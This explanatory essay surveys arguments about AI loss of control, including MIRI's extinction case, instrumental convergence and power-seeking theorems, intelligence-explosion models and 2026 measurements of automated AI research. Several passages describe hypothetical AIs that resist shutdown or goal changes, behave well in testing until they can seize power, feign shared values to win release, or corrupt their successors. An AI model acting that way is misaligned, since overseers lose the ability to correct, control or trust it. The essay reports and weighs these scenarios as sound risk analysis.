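Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* states the same position more briefly. Both go beyond loss of control and predict that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

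MIRI expects superintelligence because it thinks human ability is not a natural ceiling. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computer chips is easier than enlarging a brain.

As for agency, MIRI claims that being good at long tasks and pursuing a goal are essentially the same. To finish a large project in an unpredictable world, a system has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. If its operators try to change its goal or turn it off, they become another obstacle. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plan as soon as the opponent blocks it.

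The chess engine Stockfish is a good example of persistence without feelings, but it supports less of the argument than MIRI suggests. It wins at chess, as its programmers wanted, so it is not an example of wrong goals. It also does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program, because it considers only chess moves. The analogy works only for an AI whose plans account for the world outside its task, including the people who run it.

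MIRI expects a modern AI's goals to be wrong because developers don't write them in directly. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. The comparison is suggestive, but developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their systems and choose new training data. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection.

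Testing may not reveal the problem either. An AI that would seize power if it could has good reason to behave well until it can, so its test results could look the same as a trustworthy AI's. This is probably the hardest part of MIRI's case to answer, but it also makes the case hard to confirm. Good behaviour is consistent with either kind of AI, so people have to rely on theory and analogy to judge which kind they have.

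Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the AI to hate anyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book, compares the means that serve many different goals to petrol, which nearly all drivers need wherever they are going. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have reason to act against people early, because people might build a second superintelligence and force the first to share the world's resources. Some economists' reasoning suggests that the AI would rather trade with humans, since even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by replacing the weaker one, as people did when they switched from horses to cars.

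To explain why the AI would win, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, or about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. The comparison doesn't settle how much power that much thinking would bring, or how suddenly such an AI would arrive. One commenter on the forum version of *The Problem* objected that the argument relies on a very fast transition, and that a three-year window with near-human AI would make the outcome far harder to predict.

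### Handing decisions to more competent systems

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, from the research project AI Impacts, sets out a separate argument for gradual disempowerment. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most of the decisions in which competence matters. The systems can also manoeuvre their way into decisions that nobody gave them. Once they make most decisions, humans no longer control the future, and it turns out badly by human standards.

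Much of this argument doesn't require AI to seek power or be superintelligent. AI Impacts points out that the systems might be superior only in being cheaper or faster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted by AI Impacts, expects direct human control to get harder as machines take over management and investment as well as physical work.

AI Impacts also gives the obvious counterargument that people already use software far better than themselves at many things and don't seem to lose power by it. A driver who follows a navigation app's route still chooses the destination and will notice on arriving at the wrong place. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, instead compares people to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted grown-up to help. The child can't tell an honest candidate from one who is merely good at interviews,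 and might not notice for years that the company was being badly run.

Delegating decisions seems safe when people can judge the results and take back the power to decide. Shareholders leave nearly every decision to managers but keep some control because they can read the accounts and dismiss the board. The weak step in the argument from inferiority is therefore the one from "AI makes most decisions" to "humans have lost control". That step holds only if people can no longer check the results or replace the system. The claim that the future would then be bad needs a separate defence.

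### What the comparison with gorillas supports

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans could keep their independence alongside much more intelligent machines.

The comparison does support two modest claims. A species can end up at the mercy of another that is no stronger physically, and the dominant species can do great harm without ill will. For example, people who clear forests for farmland can destroy gorilla habitat, usually without thinking about the gorillas.

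Humans' control over other animals can't show that greater intelligence always brings control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. She also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. A lone human without tools could not govern a troop of gorillas. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and shared.

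However, this objection may not help people much. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with each other, so the correct explanation of human success could also favour AI.

The bigger difference is that AI developers start out designing the AI, choosing what it learns, testing it before release and owning the electricity supply. Gorillas never had these advantages over humans. The comparison cannot show whether developers would keep them, or what an AI would want. Some people spend their lives protecting gorillas, which they can do only because humans have the power and some humans have the right goals.

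### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, an AI that escapes control must have *general* intelligence, a greater version of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They find orthogonality plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

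Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, it has to consider actions outside the game, such as robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They think it is arbitrary to assume that such a program could realize it won't win after someone turns it off, but couldn't realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that means-end skill is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the one it has. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly define intelligence by what it does,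 so their definition includes no particular values.

Häggström allows for strange exceptions. If a more powerful AI captured the paperclip maker and offered it a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips in return for adopting a new goal, the paperclip maker would accept, because accepting would produce the most paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, uses cases of this kind to reject a strong form of orthogonality, on which any goal could last in any environment. These cases do not refute a weaker form, on which any goal could last in at least one environment.

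Häggström also says that Müller and Cannon would be right, but only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but cannot rule it out. He admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even if he is wrong, people might not be safe. If the objective truth were that only pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence might replace humans with something that feels more of it.

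The reply seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, since one meaning of intelligence is enough for the argument to be valid. It is less convincing as a prediction. People often have muddled goals and change them by thinking about them. Häggström attributes this to human confusion, but an AI that learned mostly from human writing might share that confusion.

### How goal-directed, and how different?

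Grace asks whether highly capable AI would have the kind of goals that the argument requires. The most dangerous goals are those of a *utility maximiser*, an agent that gives every outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. But no physical system can do all the calculations involved, so real systems can at best approximate a maximiser, some only very roughly. Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house without ever looking for new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more like a maximiser.

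She adds that buyers might prefer such systems. Employers tend to prefer staff who do their jobs predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers often do harm, even on a small scale, developers have a commercial reason not to build them.

MIRI's point about long tasks is the best reply. Rules for getting down a hallway don't help an AI design a new drug over five years, because nobody can list the obstacles in advance. Companies want AI that can do such work, so some persistence is very likely. But a human engineer can be extremely persistent about building a bridge without trying to take over the steel industry, so persistence doesn't imply that the AI would pursue its task by any means or when it isn't supposed to be working.

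Grace's other main question is how much an AI's goals would have to differ from human values to cause a disaster. People's values already differ, so some difference must be tolerable. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the human dislike of boredom, could produce a future that nobody wants. Grace answers that leaving out the nose would also ruin a picture of a face, yet image generators trained on many faces almost never leave it out. An AI that learned human values equally well might come close enough to avoid disaster.

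She acknowledges that the biggest weakness of this comparison is that an AI could understand what its trainers want and pretend to share their values so that they release it. Its real goals could then be almost anything, however accurately it had learned human ones. An image generator can't mislead its trainers this way, because they want only the picture from it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a partial review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith aims for enough control over both an AI's motivations and its options for people to use its work safely. The chess program illustrates why options matter, since its goal was the same whether or not it attacked the switch.

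### Do most goals really favour power?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies it follows that an agent will pursue power, or pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses its own. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back from seizing power for similar reasons.

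Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. The best-known theorem comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified case, a machine can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to rank the four states, and being switched off comes first in six of them. If every ranking is equally likely, the machine will avoid being switched off three times out of four.

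Thorstad objects that this argument counts possible goals without considering how an AI gets its actual ones. Suppose that designers replace the "off" state with nine harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. By the same method, nine of the twelve possible favourites are now harmless, so most machines would choose a harmless state. If that works, the danger is easy to fix, but if it seems absurd, then counting states was never a good guide to what a machine would do. Thorstad makes the same point about his own choice between helping an old lady across the road and robbing her, since the number of crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

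Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an imaginary agent random desires and works out which choices those desires would favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance and preserving one's desires, but not the expected bias towards survival. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. *The Veto Variable* answers that the choice of random desires is irrelevant, because premises about an agent's persistence imply that human override works against the agent whatever its goals. The dispute is then whether real systems would satisfy those premises.

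Even the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational, because the agent no longer has the goal it would be failing to pursue. Häggström's account of the paperclip maker suggests a reply: the agent has to decide whether to change while it still has the old goal, and judged by that goal, the change looks like a mistake. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The chess example assumed that it means raising the expected number of wins.

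The strongest published defence is more qualified than the original thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. He proves that when one option clearly offers more power than another, agents with random goals tend to choose it. Often, though, neither option clearly offers more. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to a half and leave the others at a sixth each.

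| Agent | Chance of a good outcome after ruling one out | Chance after boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: only one outcome is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while the other prefers to boost the good one. Nobody can say in general which option gives more power, so we can't use the thesis to predict the choice without knowing more about the agent's goals.

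Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal would give such an agent reason to seek that power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. If AI agents live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, the thesis may predict little about them. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

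This makes superintelligence more important to the argument than it appears in the table of premises. An AI doesn't need to be very intelligent to have some reason to resist correction, but that reason most reliably outweighs its other reasons when the AI can expect to succeed. Critics such as Thorstad still have a point about goals, because Tarsney assumes that nobody knows the agent's goals and does not argue that training produces random ones.

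### Capable AI that is not a unified agent

If the danger comes from agents with long-term goals, one solution is not to build them. Eric Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as designing a circuit, checking the design or developing a new service. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could do, including improving AI. But each service would finish its job within fixed limits on time and resources, and none would have long-term goals for the world.

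*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes a different proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to bring anything about. People could use it for research, or as a safeguard that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

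The usual reply is that agents would outcompete both. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself saves the time a human in the loop would take, and can also learn better by choosing its own experiments. Grace recognises that a system handling a whole project has a similar advantage, because it can do every part with the final aim in mind. But she doubts that the advantage would be large for the most important tasks, just as someone who makes a big financial decision once a year loses little by having to use a separate calculator.

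Such systems could be possible and safe even if both replies are right. But companies might not stick with them if a rival's agent were faster or cheaper, and companies have already chosen to build agents. A collection of services could also start to behave like an agent if someone connected them and gave them a long-term goal.

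## Will AI improve itself to superintelligence, and does the argument need it to?

The argument that people will lose control of AI starts from the premise that they will build a superintelligence. They might do so through ordinary research, with better chips and ideas each year. But many people who expect superintelligence soon think that AI will do most of the research, with each system helping to build a more capable one. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which would leave people much less time to find out what they have built.

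### Good's loop and Chalmers's assumption

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly relies on this process repeating. Even if it does repeat, each improvement might be so much smaller than the last that the total improvement stays small.

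The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevented it. The last step depends on his *proportionality thesis*, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next will gain 10% too, and after 25 generations AI will be nearly eleven times as intelligent as at the start. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

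Chalmers had only weak evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example covers only one step, within the human range, so it is weak evidence about the twentieth step.

He did find a neat way to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence. The argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as skill at AI research, and a correlation between that ability and the ones people care about. The correlation matters because an AI that kept getting better at AI research would be a much smaller threat to human control if its skill at strategy and persuasion did not improve.

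### A simple model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation can turn Chalmers's assumption into a number. In a simple version of their models:

S = c × R^r

- **S** is the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips.
- **R** is all the research that anyone has done on the software so far.
- **c** is a constant.
- **r** is the returns to research. Each time R doubles, S grows by a factor of 2^r.

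Suppose AI now does all the research, at a rate proportional to S, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month. Doubling S means multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is also working twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

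| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Eighth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 128 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 1.1 months |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is roughly Chalmers's proportionate case. With r = 2, the formula fits an endless series of doublings into 41 months, which would make the software infinitely good. Nobody expects this, since r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The table also shows that progress can speed up gradually when r is above 1. With r = 1.2, it takes about five years to become twice as fast.

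### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Most central estimates are a little above 1. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, cites Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 1.25 across fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but was unlikely to compress ten.

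*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade out.

Chan and colleagues average the three estimates and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has already taken over all the research and that nothing else runs short. It also relies on an average in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that output less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If output were proportional to the number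 of researchers, with the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. They could be too high because computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress they credit to better software may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they train with little. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make those estimates too low.

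It is also unclear that a rise in S would be a rise in intelligence. Ord points out that if S measures efficiency, its growth is a "labour explosion", in which developers can run more and more copies of an AI that is no cleverer. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

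But twenty million researchers can still get stuck on a step that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both making AI labour more plentiful and shrinking the set of tasks that only humans can do. In this model, the slower of the two changes sets the limit in the long run, and an explosion happens only if the returns calculated from it are above 1.

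### Will AI researchers run out of chips or time?

Researchers test most AI ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that the outcome depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to be at least possible. If σ is below 1, research output hits a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

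The evidence on which case applies is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the largest runs by the same factor. But experiments may not have to grow that much, since developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

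AI could also save computing power by choosing better experiments. The best model's lead over human experts on TasteVal is some evidence that better judgement can substitute for computing power, though it doesn't show that it could do so indefinitely.

Another limit is how long each round of self-improvement takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a large training run can take three months or more, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Ord proves that AI can't approach infinite capability in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each round adds. He thinks the generation time will probably stop shrinking at some point. Progress would then speed up as machines replaced people, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off.

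This seems to rule out the fastest takeoff scenarios, at least for loops that require training a new model. Bostrom, as quoted by Luuk, defined a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days", which is too short for even one three-month training run. Ord's result limits how often AI can improve, but each improvement could still be very large. The result is compatible with changes over a year or two that governments would find extremely hard to keep up with.

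### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will pursue power, also doubts that it will improve itself to superintelligence. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't find such evidence in Chalmers or Bostrom. He thinks the comparison with Turing supports a few steps of self-improvement at most. Bostrom described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve, and he expected the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad thinks Bostrom gave too little reason to expect this.

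One of Thorstad's main points is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so came to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is true, but the returns model already accounts for it. With r = 2, each doubling of S takes 41% more research than the one before, yet progress still accelerates because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Past chip research had no such workforce. The objection succeeds only if r is below 1, and the estimates don't settle whether it is.

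Thorstad also argues that a process can't go much faster than its slowest part allows. If a tenth of the time in a research project goes on steps that AI can't speed up, even making everything else instant would make the project only ten times as fast. This is a strong objection to endless acceleration, but it is less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

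A third argument, from Thorstad, is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess. But whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points above another has odds of ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of a hundred to one, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in odds. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens claims that intelligence is exploding, since they depend just as much on the choice of scale.

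*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about the argument that automating nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, which had barely changed since 2016. Thorstad's demand for better evidence was fair then, but in 2026 researchers began to measure the feedback loop inside the companies that build AI.

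### What the 2026 measurements show

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

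METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

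METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Acceleration looks much weaker from public models alone, because the fastest recent progress is in models that Anthropic has not released.

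If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it has probably more than doubled the speed of the research work itself. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. The research therefore has to speed up enough to make up for the inputs that AI hasn't sped up.

METR has also measured the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

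OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks closer to everyday work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the improvement could come from people learning which ones suit an agent. The agents are also expensive to run. Some researchers use $23,000 worth of computing a day on them, which leaves fewer chips for the experiments the agents are supposed to run.

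OpenAI has also published its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is evidence of unusually fast progress in pretraining. But it covers only one company's models, tested on that company's own code, and the loss alone can't show whether AI or people found the improvements. Nor does a loss that falls seven times faster mean that useful abilities are growing seven times faster.

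### Is this already an explosion?

These measurements make a feedback loop much more plausible than it was in 2024. But an explosion requires AI's contribution to keep growing enough to accelerate progress even when companies stop adding people and chips. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speed-up stays at that level, progress follows a steeper exponential, which is important but not an explosion. Anthropic and OpenAI are still adding chips, so nobody has observed the loop running by itself. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are still below the threshold for an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably approaching it.

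Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. So far, METR has found that the rate of progress has doubled once at one company, which is too little evidence to estimate how the rate will change next. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate reached before AI contributed much. In early November, the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra judged from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

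The results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by letting it make many attempts and rewarding the ones that succeed. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures, apparently starting when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Ord argues that a model could reach an infinite time horizon and still be less intelligent than a person, since an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability at the kind of task in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

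Chalmers's argument needs this correlation, which is still uncertain. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that AI research is unusually easy to check, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the model improves. AI might therefore improve itself a great deal in checkable skills. That would produce an extraordinary AI researcher, and perhaps extraordinary programmers and mathematicians, but it is much less clear that it would also produce a shrewd politician.

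### What speed adds to the argument

Suppose testers need six months to find and fix a dangerous flaw in a model. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, it would make five years' worth of today's progress in that time, and the developer would have replaced the flawed model long before the fix was ready. People could also lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems that fail in survivable ways. Ord adds that a misaligned AI doing the research could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

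Faster progress would also magnify small leads. If one company is three months ahead of its rival and progress becomes ten times faster, that lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. This could turn a modest advantage into the decisive one that Bostrom described in 2014. The need to test ideas in the physical world would slow some uses of that lead, but it would slow others, such as cyberattacks, less.

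AI could also speed up safety research, and people might be no worse off if it did so by the same factor, but that seems optimistic. Judging a safety proposal is a kind of task with no clear right answer, and most models did no better than guessing on Baig and colleagues' test of it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. For now, the danger from automated research itself appears limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

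### Which versions survive slow progress?

Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In the returns model with r = 0.5, progress slows quickly if AI is left to improve itself. But if companies keep buying chips and hiring people so that the total amount of research doubles every year, software still doubles every two years. Progress of this kind could pass human ability at one task after another without ever accelerating. It would stop if the money or the chips ran out, whereas an explosion would continue for a while without more of either.

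Slow progress would most weaken Bostrom's scenario of one dominant system, because rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to react. It would weaken MIRI's version less, because an AI that behaves well until it can win is a problem whether it takes two years or twenty to become able to win. Twenty years would, however, give researchers more chances to learn how to detect such an AI. Carlsmith's argument requires AI that is powerful and agentic, but doesn't depend on how it became so.

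Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Slow progress might even make it more likely, because people are more willing to hand decisions to a system that has worked well for years.

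## Does greater intelligence give an AI power over people?

However quickly AI improves, the argument for loss of control also depends on its last premise, that a superintelligent AI would prevail over people who try to stop it. An AI could be far more intelligent than any person and still be powerless if it knew nothing useful or couldn't act on the world. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how an AI could use its intelligence to gain power and how long that would take.

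### Intelligence, knowledge and access

Luuk, whose test of intelligence compares systems with equal knowledge, combines intelligence with knowledge and access in a formula for how much an AI can achieve:

Competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

- **I** is intelligence, the skill of picking hypotheses that turn out to be right.
- **K** is knowledge, meaning whatever the AI can look up without running an experiment or breaking into anything.
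- **C** is what Luuk calls control: the actions that the AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical reach. "Access" is a clearer name, because an AI can have plenty of it while people remain in charge.

I, K and C each run from 0 to 1. I × K × C covers making discoveries and using them, K × C covers following known procedures, and C alone covers what anybody with that access could do, such as pressing a button.

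A brilliant, fully informed AI with very little access (I = 1, K = 1, C = 0.1) scores 0.3, while an unintelligent, ignorant dictator (I = 0.1, K = 0.2, C = 1) scores 1.22. Luuk argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, no matter how clever he was, because he lacked algebraic notation and two thousand years of measurements. But leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state.

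These examples are convincing, but the formula isn't evidence. Luuk presents it as an accounting device, and an AI with no access scores zero by design because every term contains C. The formula also takes access as given, but the worry about superintelligence is that it would use its intelligence to get more access, for example by stealing a password or persuading an employee to grant it.

### The conditions for a fast catastrophe

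Luuk deals with this by setting out a chain of conditions that would together produce a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough access to cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and the access together make it able to cause one.
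6. It uses that ability quickly.

Intelligence guarantees only the first condition. An AI that needs a new pathogen or material has to wait for experiments, which may take months or years. If it only has to get past the login of an existing dangerous system, it may need no new knowledge. When the missing knowledge and access are both digital, an AI could get them at the speed of software, and Luuk accepts that a fast catastrophe is plausible in this case. A catastrophe could also happen without this chain, either slowly or by accident.

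### How much faster is a more intelligent agent?

To estimate what intelligence adds, Luuk models research as a search through a list of hypotheses, most of them useless. At each step, an agent picks the best hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. An agent with b = 1 always picks the best one, and an agent with b = 0 only guesses. If a share p of the hypotheses is productive, the chance that any one pick is productive is b + (1 − b)p. An agent with intelligence b1 is therefore faster than one with intelligence b2 by this factor:

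Speed-up = [b1 + (1 − b1)p] / [b2 + (1 − b2)p]

With b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the more intelligent agent is 0.905/0.145, or about 6.2, times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing also works well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up rises towards its upper limit of b1/b2, which is 9 in this example.

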